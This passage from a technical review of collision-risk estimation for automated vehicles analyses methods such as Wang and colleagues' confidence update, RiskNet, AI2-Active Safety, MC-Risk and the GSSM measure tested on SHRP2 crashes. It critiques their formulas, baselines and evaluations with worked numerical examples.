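The effect of the confidence update is easier to isolate, because the researchers ran the same networks with and without it. They also compared them with a 2009 method by Althoff, Stursberg and Buss, which uses hand-set rules for how drivers change their acceleration and doesn't anticipate lane changes. The first two columns of results below give the average accuracy of position forecasts two seconds ahead on randomly chosen highD trajectories. Accuracy here is apparently the share of probability in or next to the cell where the car ended up. The last two columns come from a pair of simulated cut-ins.

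| Method | Accuracy, keeping lane | Accuracy, changing lane | Crash: probability 2.6 s before impact | Near miss: highest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 rules | 43% | 27% | about 5% | over 40% |
| Networks, no update | 45% | 30% | 10% | 16% |
| Networks, three values of β | 49% | 35% | not stated | 7% |
| Networks, five values of β | 53% | 39% | about 20% | 3% |

On real driving, replacing the 2009 rules with the networks raised accuracy by two to four percentage points, and the update with five values added another seven or eight. Even the networks' smaller gain can't be credited to interaction alone, because they also use the car's history and anticipate lane changes.

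In every example that Wang and colleagues plot, the belief ended up on the smallest $\beta$, so the update made the forecasts narrower, contrary to what its description suggests. During a lane change this took about four seconds. The networks' standard deviations were evidently too large to begin with, probably because of how the networks were trained. For simplicity, the researchers assumed that the uncertainty in position at each step comes only from the acceleration during that step. Over 0.4 seconds, an acceleration error of 1 metre per second squared moves a car by only 0.08 metres. To account for a position error of 0.2 metres that had built up over several steps, the network would have to output an acceleration spread of 2.5 metres per second squared, which is implausibly wide for motorway driving.

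If that is right, dividing every standard deviation by a constant three might have given similar results. The researchers didn't test a fixed correction, and they didn't test a driver who suddenly stops behaving as forecast, which is the case the update was designed for.

The accuracy measure also favours narrow forecasts. If a driver will stay in lane with probability 0.6 and move over with probability 0.4, a forecast with exactly those probabilities scores 52% on average, while one that assigns probability 1 to staying averages 60%. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the collision probabilities are better calibrated.

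### Simulated cut-ins, false alarms and warning times

The highD recordings contain no dangerous events. In *Prediction-Based Reachability Analysis for Collision Risk Assessment on Highways*, a precursor without the confidence update, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all of the trajectories had a collision probability of zero whichever method they used. This is mildly reassuring about false alarms in ordinary traffic, but it meant they had to simulate dangerous events.

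In the 2024 paper's simulated crash, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s in the middle lane, and a car travelling at 25 m/s in the right lane starts moving into the middle lane from 15 metres ahead. The near miss differs only in the other car's speed, which is 27 m/s. Wang and colleagues use an alarm threshold of 5%. Only the version with five values of $\beta$ stays below it throughout the near miss, and that version also gives a clear warning of the crash. At a threshold of 10%, the version with three values would also stay below it in the near miss. In the crash, the networks without the update were already at 10% with 2.6 seconds left, so the update gave little extra warning at the 5% threshold in this example. The researchers leave the choice of threshold to future work.

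They then varied both speeds from 20 to 35 metres per second, which gave 256 cut-ins. Only the 33 in which the ego vehicle was 4 to 6 metres per second faster ended in a crash. The analysis of warning times covers 21 of these, without explanation. Exactly 21 had a difference of 5 or 6, so they may have dropped the 12 with a difference of 4. The versions with the confidence update gave the longest average warning at every threshold, but the paper shows this only in a graph. The 2022 paper reports that, over 33 simulated crashes, the networks without the update passed a probability of 20% on average 0.76 seconds before the 2009 rules did, which is about 23 metres of road at 30 metres per second.

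The other 223 cut-ins ended without a crash and could have been used to test for false alarms, but the 2024 paper reports results for only two of them. One is the near miss. In the other, with speeds of 30 and 28, the cars never entered the unsafe set, so the method kept the probability at zero without running the networks.

These crashes also involve very little interaction. The simulated drivers follow a rule that responds to the car ahead in their own lane, so the ego vehicle holds its speed while the other car drifts into its side. With only two cars on the road, the only neighbour the forecast for the car cutting in can use is an ego vehicle that never changes speed. The longer warnings must therefore come mostly from the other car's own movements. A real driver in the middle lane would probably have braked or used the horn.

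Wang and colleagues estimated that the probability calculation would take 30 to 50 milliseconds on an advanced graphics processor. Running it continuously could use a tenth of an electric car's power. That is a practical reason to use the backward check, which lets the car skip the calculation in most traffic. They had not yet tested the method on a real vehicle.

### Later work

The forecasting networks can be replaced by others that also give bell curves over acceleration, but newer networks forecast whole trajectories. Researchers have since developed the other parts separately. *Fast Direction-Conditioned Reachability for Motion Prediction Under Model Uncertainty* (Das and Ornik, 2026) computes a forward set's reach in a single direction, because a planner often needs to know only how far another vehicle could move towards the ego vehicle. This took 0.154 seconds, against 0.457 for the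 full set. In the reported directions, the result fell up to 4.8% short of the full set, so it can't support a strict guarantee without a margin. *DualShield* (2026) uses a backward set like the one above as a safety certificate inside the ego vehicle's planner.

*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the confidence update. It replaces the fixed limits on the other driver with limits learned during the encounter. The method draws an ellipse around the accelerations seen so far and enlarges it whenever a new one falls outside. The forward set then covers what this driver seems likely to do, which is much less than everything the car can do. The planner also keeps ready a backup path that avoids the whole set. Yang and colleagues report more efficient and comfortable driving in simulation and in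 real-world experiments.

The weakness is that the ellipse grows only after an unexpected maneuver, and the first hard swerve may cause the crash. Yang and colleagues note that starting with the worst-case accelerations makes the method compatible with a worst-case analysis. But the ellipse never shrinks, so starting there would also lose the benefit of learning. The belief over $\beta$, by contrast, can narrow again after a driver settles down.

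*Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (2026) calculates a collision probability for each intention the other driver might have. It includes uncertainty about the ego vehicle's position, which Wang and colleagues left out by treating its planned path as known. For each intention, it finds the moment when the outlines of the two vehicles are closest. Using only that moment would avoid counting the same path several times, but would leave out any risk at other moments.

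## Neural trajectory forecasts turned into risk: RiskNet and AI2-Active Safety

Wang and colleagues forecast a driver's acceleration and calculated positions from it. Most recent networks instead forecast several complete paths for each nearby vehicle and give each path a probability, such as 70% that a car stays in its lane and 30% that it moves over. Researchers call this a multimodal forecast. A planning module still needs these paths converted into a measure of danger. RiskNet (2025) converts them into a force between vehicles, while AI2-Active Safety (2025) converts them into times to collision (TTC).

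### From several futures to a probability

The most direct conversion checks every pair of possible paths. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* gives the formula as

$$P(\text{collision}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \chi_{ij}\; p_i\; q_j$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the ego vehicle takes its path $i$, $q_j$ is the probability that another vehicle takes path $j$, and $\chi_{ij}$ is 1 if those two paths collide and 0 if they don't. Suppose a car is overtaking the ego vehicle. It will cut in sharply with probability 5%, merge later with probability 25% and stay in its lane with probability 70%. The ego vehicle will hold its speed with probability 60% and ease off with probability 40%. If the cars collide only when a sharp cut-in meets an ego vehicle that holds its speed, the collision probability is 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%. Multiplying assumes that the two choices are independent,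 so the 3% is too high if the ego vehicle eases off because of the cut-in.

With several other vehicles, the order of possible collisions matters too, because a car that has already crashed can't have the next collision. *Parallel Multi-Hypothesis Algorithm for Criticality Estimation in Traffic and Collision Avoidance* gives the earliest collision its full probability and multiplies the probability of each later one by the chance that no earlier one happened. If the first collision has a probability of 10% and the second 20%, the total is 10% plus 90% of 20%, or 28%.

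Real forecasts also have spread around each path, so each manoeuvre has its own collision probability. If the sharp cut-in leads to a collision 90% of the time and the other manoeuvres never do, the weighted sum is 4.5%. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* warns that such a sum can understate the risk when an unlikely manoeuvre is the dangerous one. The 4.5% is the correct overall probability if the forecast is correct, but it is below the 5% alarm threshold that Wang and colleagues used, and it does not show that the sharp cut-in would probably lead to a collision. A planner could reasonably use both the 4.5% overall probability and the 90% probability for the cut-in.

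The spread causes another problem if a program draws it independently at each time step. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tests a planner that brakes for a stationary obstacle when the estimated collision probability passes a threshold. The researchers sampled 500 whole trajectories per case and counted those that came too close at any of nine time steps. Their model makes random choices that apply to the whole path, so a path near the obstacle at one step is usually near it at the next. It did better in this test than a more conventional network that added independent noise at every step, even though it was no better at forecasting single positions.

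### RiskNet: a force between vehicles

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskNet*, borrowed the idea of a force field from physics. They start from the energy that a collision between the ego vehicle $i$ and another road user $j$ would release, and divide it by the distance between them:

$$F_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \cdot \frac{1}{r_{ij}} \cdot \frac{1}{2}\, k_j\, C_j\, \frac{m_i m_j}{m_i + m_j}\, \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2$$

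Here $m$ is mass, $v$ is velocity and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between the two. $k_j$, between 0 and 1, represents how dangerous that type of road user is, and $C_j$ represents the surroundings, such as speed limits and traffic signals. Two 1,500-kilogram cars that are 10 metres apart, with a speed difference of 5 metres per second, give a result of 938 newtons if all the other factors are 1.

The force depends on the difference in velocity, so it is zero when two cars travel at the same speed, even if they are only a few metres apart. Like TTC, it gives no warning in that case. But it also depends on mass, so it includes some of the severity that a plain collision probability leaves out. If a 30-tonne lorry replaces one of the cars, the force nearly doubles.

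The directional factor $\alpha_{ij}$ should give more weight to vehicles coming towards the ego vehicle. Liu and colleagues took it from the Doppler effect, which raises the pitch of an approaching siren:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{w + v_i \cos\theta}{w - v_j \cos\theta}\right) \cdot e^{-\beta \sin^2\theta}$$

The wave speed $w$ is a constant, $\beta$ is usually between 0.5 and 2, and $\theta$ is the angle between the two vehicles' velocities. With that definition, the factor is above 1 for vehicles travelling in the same direction ($\theta$ = 0 degrees) and below 1 for an oncoming vehicle ($\theta$ = 180 degrees), which is the wrong way round. Liu and colleagues describe 180 degrees as the case of a car ahead going the same way and say the factor grows there, but their formula makes it shrink. They may have meant an angle measured from the line joining the two vehicles, but they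 define it by the velocities again when they apply the formula to forecasts. An oncoming car still gets a large force because its relative speed is so high.

### Adding the forecast

The force above describes the present moment. To look ahead, Liu and colleagues built a forecasting network based on the design of *MTP-GO* (Westny, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2023). The network represents the scene as a graph and processes the recent past step by step, updating its internal description of each vehicle with information from that vehicle's neighbours. A second network then steps forward in time and produces inputs for a learned equation of motion, which keeps the forecast paths smooth. The output is a set of possible futures (eight in MTP-GO), each with a probability, a path, and a spread around the path that grows with time.

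For each future $l$ and each time step $p$, Liu and colleagues put the forecast position into the force formula. They then weight the forces by the probabilities $\pi_l$ and add everything up:

$$R_i = \sum_{p} \omega_p \sum_{j} I_{ij} \sum_{l} \pi_l\, F^{\,l}_{ij}(p)$$

The indicator $I_{ij}$ is 1 for road users that interact with the ego vehicle and 0 for the rest, and $\omega_p$ is a weight for each time step. Interaction therefore enters the calculation twice, through the forecaster's graph and through the forces. The published equations use only the centre line of each predicted trajectory, so the spread that the network computes around it doesn't affect the risk. The formula uses the other vehicle's average speed from the present to the forecast time step, so it overestimates the speed of a car that brakes hard at the end of the forecast.

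$R_i$ is a score, not a probability. It has no upper limit and grows with the number of vehicles and time steps covered. Harmless cars coming into range raise it unless the indicator excludes them, whereas they lowered the estimate in the 2019 Loughborough formula, which divided by the number of vehicles. The only probabilities in the calculation are the chances that a vehicle takes each path, and no step checks whether two vehicles would touch.

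As a result, the score can change little when a collision becomes much more likely. Suppose that at some moment in the forecast the overtaking car's centre is five metres further along the road than the ego vehicle's, and both cars are five metres long. If the overtaking car has cut in, the bumpers are touching. If it has stayed in its own lane, 3.5 metres to the side, the centres are 6.1 metres apart and the cars have not collided. At the same relative speed, the collision scores only 22% higher than the harmless case. Raising the probability of the cut-in from 5% to 50% would therefore raise the score by about 10%, while a collision probability would rise tenfold.

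### One cut-in, moment by moment

Liu and colleagues compare RiskNet with four other measures on three scenes recorded at 25 frames per second. In the third, the ego vehicle, a car, keeps its lane while a faster car comes up from behind, overtakes it and cuts in. The scene runs from frame 10 to frame 140, or 5.2 seconds.

TTC and time headway (the time the ego vehicle needs to reach the point where the car ahead is now) responded only briefly, after the other car had entered the lane. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum safe distances, gave a moderate warning at the cut-in. NC Field, an earlier force-field method, responded too late because it does not account for threats from behind. RiskNet's score was already high before the other car finished overtaking, which Liu and colleagues take as evidence that the method anticipated the danger.

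The force formula suggests a simpler explanation. The next table uses invented speeds, with the ego vehicle travelling at 30 metres per second, and sets the directional and other factors to 1.

| Overtaking car | Distance between centres | Force | TTC at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m behind, next lane, at 35 m/s | 20.3 m | 460 N | none |
| Alongside, at 35 m/s | 3.5 m | 2,680 N | none |
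| 10 m ahead, in the ego vehicle's lane, at 35 m/s | 10 m | 940 N | none |
| Same place, after braking to 25 m/s | 10 m | 940 N | 1 second |

The force peaks when the cars are side by side and falls as the other car moves into the ego vehicle's lane. The formula squares the speed difference, so it gives the same force whether the car ahead is pulling away at 5 metres per second or closing at that speed. The directional factor makes this slightly worse by giving a little less weight to the slower car. In the last row, the ego vehicle has one second to react, but the force is about a third of what it was during the overtaking.

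The forecast can add to these present-moment forces, and a car alongside does constrain the vehicle by removing the option of swerving. But an ordinary overtake that never became a cut-in would produce the same peak. If RiskNet's early warning comes from this peak, it would also go off for every car that passes. Liu and colleagues could have tested this on the highD motorway recordings, which contain more than 110,000 vehicle paths. All three of their comparison scenes were dangerous, so the comparison can reveal missed dangers but not false alarms.

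### What Liu and colleagues tested

The data came from highD and two similar German sets, inD (four urban junctions) and rounD (roundabouts). Liu and colleagues report that the forecaster had an average displacement error (the mean distance between forecast and actual positions over the whole forecast) of 0.44 metres and a final displacement error (the distance at the end) of 1.35 metres. They present these figures as the results for four example scenes. They test no other forecaster, so the closest comparison is MTP-GO itself. Over five seconds, its two versions had final errors of 1.07 and 1.16 metres on highD and just under 3 metres on rounD.

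Westny and colleagues compute both displacement errors from only the most probable future. This works for comparing forecasters, but risk often depends on less probable futures. If a car has a 5% chance of cutting in and the network estimates 1%, the mistake will hardly change the displacement errors. A likelihood score, which rewards a network for giving high probability to what actually happened, is more sensitive to such mistakes. Liu and colleagues also report a likelihood score (an average of −1.22, where lower is better) and describe the forecasts as calibrated, but a likelihood score doesn't test calibration.

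*Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) tested calibration directly by grouping predicted futures by their stated probability and checking how often each one was the closest match to the real path. The probabilities also depended on how many futures the network could predict. With four, the "go straight" future split into a fast one and a slow one. There is another reason to check RiskNet's calibration. Westny and colleagues trained on a version of highD with extra lane changes, and if Liu and colleagues did the same, their network may predict lane changes too often, as Wang and colleagues' networks may.

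Liu and colleagues write that RiskNet is more accurate than the four older measures, but the comparison consists of curves for the three scenes. They do not report how often each measure was right, and the recordings have no crash or conflict labels from which to calculate this. Their claim that RiskNet generalises well is based on applying it to motorways, junctions and roundabouts. They report no test on unfamiliar roads, in which the forecaster would be trained on some locations and its errors measured on others.

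### AI2-Active Safety: groups of vehicles

*AI2-Active Safety* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures danger by TTC but does not assume constant speed. A neural network forecasts several possible futures for the surrounding traffic, and a physical model describes how vehicles move on a sloping road. Together they give a TTC for each future.

The network represents the traffic as a hypergraph, in which a single link can join any number of vehicles, rather than only two as in an ordinary graph. Suppose a car in the right-hand lane is stuck behind a slow lorry, and the ego vehicle is coming up in the middle lane with another car close behind it. Whether the first car pulls out depends jointly on the lorry's speed and the gaps in front of and behind the ego vehicle. A hypergraph can represent this with one link joining all four vehicles, while an ordinary graph needs several.

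In a typical hypergraph network, each link combines data from its members, and each vehicle then updates its description from all the links it belongs to. An ordinary graph network can achieve something similar by passing information between paired vehicles several times, so group links aren't guaranteed to do better. Wu and colleagues therefore ran an ablation with a graph of pairs.

### A sloping road and a shrinking gap

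The physical part is a bicycle model, as in the 2019 Loughborough network. A simple version with a road gradient is

$$\dot{x} = v\cos\psi \qquad \dot{y} = v\sin\psi \qquad \dot{\psi} = \frac{v}{\ell}\tan\delta \qquad \dot{v} = a - g\sin\phi$$

where a dot means the rate of change, $\psi$ is the heading, $\ell$ the distance between the axles, $\delta$ the steering angle, $a$ the acceleration from the engine and brakes, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $\phi$ the slope. The last term is the effect of the hill. On a 4% downhill gradient it adds about 0.4 metres per second squared. Over five seconds that moves a car forward by an extra five metres, which is more than a car's length and enough to turn a near miss into a collision.

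However, drivers normally compensate for a hill by easing off the accelerator, and then the two terms cancel. The gradient matters mainly when a car is already braking as hard as it can, or when a model takes its accelerations from flat roads. Accelerations taken from recorded paths already include the effect of the hill, so adding the gradient term would count it twice.

*Virtual Roads, Smarter Safety* (2025) describes a simulated copy of a real road on which Wu and colleagues plan to test their framework, and it sets out the collision calculation for this kind of model. Starting from the present state of two vehicles, solve the equations of motion forwards in time and find the first moment at which they come too close:

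$$t_c = \min\{\, t \ge 0 : \lVert p_i(t) - p_j(t) \rVert \le D \,\}$$

Here $p_i(t)$ and $p_j(t)$ are the vehicles' positions and $D$ is a threshold distance. The same calculation covers obstacles and the edge of the road. A single threshold works poorly for vehicles because they are long and narrow. If $D$ is five metres, the distance at which two cars in the same lane touch bumpers, a car passing 3.5 metres to the side would also count as a collision. But if $D$ is two metres, a rear-end crash would register only after the cars had overlapped by three metres.

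In their abstract, Wu and colleagues describe the gap between vehicles as the solution of a stochastic differential equation. Unlike an ordinary differential equation, which has one solution for each starting state, a stochastic one includes random disturbances at every instant, so it has many possible solutions, some more likely than others. The method in the body of the paper is simpler, because the only randomness is in which future happens. For each future that the network forecasts, a Runge–Kutta routine solves the equations numerically in small steps, estimating the rate of change at several points within each step. Wu and colleagues then weight the results by the probabilities of the futures.

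### A distribution of times to collision

The outcome is a list of TTCs with a probability for each, and it contains a collision probability in the strict sense. The chance of a collision within $\tau$ seconds is the total weight of the futures whose TTC is $\tau$ or less:

$$P(\text{TTC} \le \tau) = \sum_{l} \pi_l\, \mathbf{1}[\,\text{TTC}_l \le \tau\,]$$

The overtaking car from earlier shows how this differs from an ordinary TTC. The times are invented.

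| Future of the overtaking car | Probability | TTC |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts in sharply | 5% | 1.8 s |
| Merges later, then slows | 25% | 6 s |
| Stays in its lane | 70% | none |

The probability of a collision is 5% within five seconds and 30% within ten. The constant-speed TTC at the same moment is infinite, because the car is still travelling straight ahead in the next lane. It is worth keeping the full distribution, because a single weighted average would be a poor summary. Most of the weight has no TTC, and averaging over the rest gives 5.3 seconds, which hides the cut-in less than two seconds away.

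These probabilities also depend on the ego vehicle's path. If the calculation assumes that the ego vehicle continues without responding, the 30% is the chance of a collision in that case.

### What Wu and colleagues compared

Wu and colleagues measured forecasting accuracy on NGSIM (the American motorway recordings) and highD by root mean square error, the square root of the average squared distance between forecast and actual positions. They compared their model with seven other interaction-aware models and a constant-speed forecast, the only non-interactive baseline.

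The paper's results table gives the constant-speed forecast an error of 4.90 metres on NGSIM and 1.12 metres on highD, but in the text Wu and colleagues give errors of over 8 metres on NGSIM and over 5 metres on highD. The two sets of figures might be for different forecast lengths. Westny and colleagues, for instance, found that a constant-speed forecast on highD was off by 1.49 metres on average over five seconds and by 4.01 metres at the end. The choice of figures greatly affects any claimed improvement over constant speed. A network with an error of 0.6 metres on highD would have cut the constant-speed error by 46% using the table's figure and by more than 88% using the text's.

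Constant speed is also a weak baseline for testing interaction, because a network could beat it by learning how drivers accelerate and change lanes, without using any information about other vehicles. A fairer test would include a network that receives only the target vehicle's own past. Westny and colleagues included one, and its final error on highD was 1.68 metres, compared with 4.01 for constant speed and 1.07 for the better version of MTP-GO. The network without neighbour information therefore achieved about four-fifths of MTP-GO's gain over constant speed on motorways, though the two networks also differ in other ways.

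Wu and colleagues also compared their TTC with the traditional one. A trajectory forecast can be checked against the path the vehicle actually took, but in traffic where nobody crashed, there is no actual collision time to check a TTC against. Its error can only be measured relative to another calculation, such as a TTC worked out from the recorded positions.

The share of predicted collisions within five seconds ranged from at most 0.5% to 3%, depending on the method. These can't be crash rates for ordinary driving, because a 3% chance in every five seconds would mean a collision about every three minutes, and 0.5% would mean one about every 17 minutes. They are more believable as estimates of how often vehicles would collide if somebody failed to react, or as figures for unusually dangerous moments. A higher share is better only if the extra predictions pick out encounters that really were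 close to a crash, and Wu and colleagues used no crash data that could settle this. Their system, like RiskNet, has been compared only with recorded trajectories and with other calculations made from them.

*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) makes the same criticism of all methods that infer risk from forecasts: their outputs depend mainly on modelling assumptions and have not been calibrated directly against observed collisions.

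### Successors in 2026

Some newer work improves the forecast or the risk map without testing the risk values. *From Cues to Horizons* (2026) reverses the usual order by feeding a learned risk field back into the forecaster, on the theory that drivers react to danger they expect. Its position error at five seconds on highD was 25.0% lower than the baseline methods', but this again measures only the forecast. Chai and Cai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware risk assessment and GRU-based risk level map generation*, argue that existing methods still don't make full use of the uncertainty in multimodal forecasts, which is true of RiskNet because it doesn't use its spreads. They also add roadside equipment to the vehicle's own sensors.

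*Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments* (2026) accounts for vehicles that the ego vehicle can't see by placing imaginary ones in the hidden parts of the scene and forecasting their paths too. The method scales risk to between 0 and 1 on a grid of half-metre squares, but this scaling only sets the range and doesn't make the values probabilities. A neural network then learns from Waymo's driving recordings to reproduce the map in under 7 milliseconds. The network's training targets come from the risk formula, so good agreement with them shows that it has learned the formula.

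Link, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MC-Risk*, tested a risk field on simulated collisions. They report that nobody had previously measured a risk field on a standard public benchmark. They built on a model by Jiang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *EDRF*, which defines risk as the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. Each forecast path becomes a ridge of risk on a map. The ridge is highest at the vehicle, falls to zero at the end of the path, and widens with distance, curvature and speed. Link and colleagues multiply each ridge by the probability of the path and by a "virtual mass" that depends on the vehicle's weight, type and speed. They then add separate fields for pedestrians and the road layout.

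The benchmark, RiskBench, has 6,916 simulated scenarios, of which Link and colleagues used those that end in a collision. The task is to identify the road users that pose the risk. The F1 score in the table is high only if precision and recall are both high, and the last column covers only the final second before the moment of greatest risk.

| Method | F1 | F1, last second |
|---|---|---|
| MC-Risk | 68.6% | 90.8% |
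| Flag everything within a fixed distance | 65.7% | 82.0% |
| Kalman filter, then check for overlap | 59.0% | 80.3% |
| Neural forecaster QCNet, then check for overlap | 51.8% | 65.4% |

A simple distance rule beat the neural forecaster by 14 points. The forecaster isn't necessarily at fault, because Link and colleagues name QCNet as one forecaster that can supply MC-Risk's own paths. A yes-or-no check on whether a few thin paths cross overlooks near misses in the forecast, but a wide ridge still registers them. How forecasts are converted into risk may therefore matter more than how good the forecasts are, at least for this task, although MC-Risk also gains from its pedestrian and road fields.

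MC-Risk leads the distance rule by only three points, and part of that lead could come from the scoring. The F1 score uses whichever alarm threshold works best on the test scenes, while the baselines ran with their default settings. The distance rule scored higher on a measure that tracks risky road users over time, with 77.1% against 74.0%. Every scene ends in a collision, so the test can't show how often MC-Risk would raise an alarm in a scene that ends safely.

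*Which Trajectory Is Safer?* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in checking a score against outcomes. Its measure, FutureRisk, scores a drive afterwards, so it can't give a warning. It compares the time the ego vehicle had left with the time it needed. The estimate of the time needed starts from a physical formula (reaction time, plus closing speed divided by available braking, plus a margin), and a neural network can adjust its typical value by at most a factor of two in either direction. On two simulated driving datasets, DeepAccident and Bench2Drive, the score agreed with recorded collisions better than existing surrogate safety measures did. It also worked on one dataset after training on the other, a kind of transfer test that RiskNet lacks.

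FutureRisk combines the risks from the vehicles in a scene as though they were independent, so ten vehicles that each pose a 2% risk give a total risk of 18%. Luo and colleagues therefore compare scores only between drives with the same surrounding traffic.

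## A risk measure learned from normal driving and tested on real crashes

RiskNet and AI2-Active Safety estimate danger from a forecast, and their developers tested neither on real crashes. The Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) uses no forecast. A neural network learns from ordinary driving how much space road users normally leave in a given situation, and the measure scores how unusually close a new encounter is. Jiao (2026), in *Proactive Collision Risk Quantification in Multi-directional Traffic Interactions*, a doctoral dissertation from Delft University of Technology, tested it on 2,591 real crashes and near-crashes. The training data included none of these events and no other crashes.

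### Scoring how unusual a gap is

Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *A unified probabilistic approach to traffic conflict detection*, point out that a TTC of three seconds can be dangerous for cars moving fast on a motorway and harmless for cars slowing towards an urban junction. They therefore compare each encounter with similar ones instead of using a fixed threshold.

GSSM considers the ego vehicle and one other road user at a time. Its inputs include their speeds, relative heading and widths, and the direction in which the other one lies. For that combination, the network estimates a curve showing how the distance between two such road users varies in normal driving. If $F(s)$ is the share of comparable encounters with less space than the present distance $s$, the score is

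$$M = \log_{10}\left(\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln\,(1 - F(s))}\right)$$

The chance that $n$ comparable encounters all have more space than this one is $(1 - F(s))^n$. The fraction inside the brackets is the $n$ at which that chance is 50%. If 99% of comparable encounters have more space, $n$ is about 69, because $0.99^{69}$ is almost exactly one half. The base-10 logarithm of 69 is 1.84.

| Comparable encounters with more space | $n$ | Score |
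|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 6.6 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 69 | 1.84 |
| 99.79% | 331 | 2.52 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 2.84 |

Among the rarer encounters, each extra point means the gap is about ten times as unusual. An encounter with more space than the median has a negative score. The fourth row is the alarm threshold that Jiao used to study what contributes to danger. It was chosen for having the highest precision among thresholds that catch at least 85% of events.

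The same gap can score very differently in different situations. Suppose one car follows another at 8 metres and at the same speed. The next table uses invented typical gaps and assumes that the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Situation | Median gap | Encounters with less space | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue moving at 5 m/s | 10 m | 33% | 0.24 |
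| Motorway at 30 m/s | 40 m | 0.06% | 3.03 |

TTC is infinite in both rows because the gap isn't closing. GSSM distinguishes them because few drivers leave 8 metres at motorway speed.

But the score measures how rare a gap is, which doesn't always match how dangerous it is. If most drivers on a road follow too closely, the network will learn that this is normal and give another tailgater a score near zero. Similarly, the score adjusts for a wet road only as much as drivers do. If they leave the same gaps in rain as in the dry, the score will be the same, even though cars need longer to stop.

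### The case against forecasting

One of the two assumptions GSSM depends on is that, in a given context, less space means more risk. Jiao and colleagues cite several studies in which people grew less comfortable as other vehicles came closer. The assumption is fairly mild because GSSM compares spacing only between encounters at similar speeds and angles.

The other assumption is that dangerous encounters are the extremes of ordinary ones, so that a curve fitted to normal driving also gives information about crashes. Threshold excess models rely on the same assumption, and the objection about distracted drivers applies here too. GSSM depends on it less, because it only has to rank dangerous encounters above safe ones, whereas a threshold excess model estimates the number of crashes by extending its curve to the point of contact.

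GSSM's developers also argue that models based on predicted motion fail when drivers behave abnormally before a crash. A forecaster trained on ordinary traffic learns that drivers brake when they approach a queue. If one driver is looking at a phone and doesn't brake, the forecaster may keep predicting that the car will stop, so the estimated risk stays low until very late. GSSM doesn't depend on predicting what the driver will do. Its score rises because few attentive drivers get that close to a queue at that speed.

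The argument is strong against measures that use learned forecasters but much weaker against those that use simple physics. A distracted driver carries on at the same speed, as TTC assumes, so TTC should work well in that case. GSSM can also be inaccurate when behaviour is abnormal. Cars in ordinary driving rarely close on a queue at 20 metres per second from 30 metres away, so the network has few comparable encounters to learn from and has to extrapolate. The test couldn't show whether GSSM handles abnormal behaviour better than learned forecasters do, because it didn't compare GSSM with any measure that used one.

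### Turning driving records into a test

The events come from the SHRP2 Naturalistic Driving Study, an American project that recorded volunteers' everyday driving in instrumented cars. Jiao reconstructed the paths of the vehicles involved and describes the result as the largest set of crash and near-crash trajectories so far, though it leaves out many of the original events.

| Stage | Crashes | Near-crashes |
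|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 1,942 | 6,953 |
| Paths reconstructed | 1,402 | 5,262 |
| Passed the filters | 282 | 4,593 |
| Other road user identified | 110 | 2,481 |

The final test included about 6% of the recorded crashes and 36% of the near-crashes. Some exclusions were unavoidable, because a car that hits a kerb on its own has no other road user to keep its distance from. Still, near-crashes make up 96% of the final set, and the results don't show how GSSM did on the 110 crashes alone.

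The final set is also mostly rear-end events (69%), because the cars' forward radar tracks the vehicle ahead most reliably. Crossing or turning events make up less than 4%, although Jiao notes at the start of the dissertation that over half of collisions between road users happen at intersections.

The SHRP2 annotations don't identify which road user the ego vehicle nearly hit, so Jiao used a vote across the risk measures. Each measure's vote went to the road user with the highest average risk during the danger period, provided that this road user's risk had been lower beforehand. An event stayed in the test if one candidate won more than a third of the votes and less than a third went against it.

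The measures under test therefore helped to decide the right answers. Going by the list of models, at least eight versions of GSSM and four older measures were used in the vote. If all eight versions of GSSM picked the wrong vehicle, the event could not enter the test with the right one, even if all four older measures had picked it. This may matter little for rear-end events, where the car in front is the obvious candidate, but it could matter more at a busy junction. *Data underlying the publication* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) includes the processed data and the results of each stage, so other researchers could repeat the vote with the older measures alone.

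The danger period starts at the annotated start of the event or 4.5 seconds before impact, whichever is earlier. The safe cases are other road users that the ego vehicle met earlier in the same recordings. Each safe period lasts two to five seconds and ends at least three seconds before the event begins. Jiao left out safe periods with braking harder than 1.5 metres per second squared, which is still quite gentle braking. This keeps out real conflicts, but it also removes many ordinary encounters that are most likely to cause false alarms.

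### Accuracy and warning time

Jiao compared GSSM with four measures that use current positions and speeds in two dimensions. Anticipated Collision Time divides the shortest distance between two road users by how fast that distance is shrinking. Two-dimensional TTC takes the smaller of the lengthwise and sideways times to collision. Time Advantage is the expected interval between two road users passing through the same spot, and the Emergency Index measures how strong an evasive action is needed.

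The GSSM in this comparison was trained on lane changes on German motorways and used only current motion as input. The false alarm columns below are averages calculated from Jiao's reported partial areas under the curve of recall against false alarms.

| Measure | Area under precision-recall curve | False alarms while catching 80–90% of events | False alarms while catching 90–100% | Median warning |
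|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSSM | 0.900 | 10% | 27% | 2.60 s |
| Emergency Index | 0.842 | 40% | 75% | 2.26 s |
| Anticipated Collision Time | 0.824 | 12% | 44% | 2.78 s |
| Two-dimensional TTC | 0.818 | 15% | 86% | 2.83 s |
| Time Advantage | 0.700 | 25% | 59% | 1.73 s |

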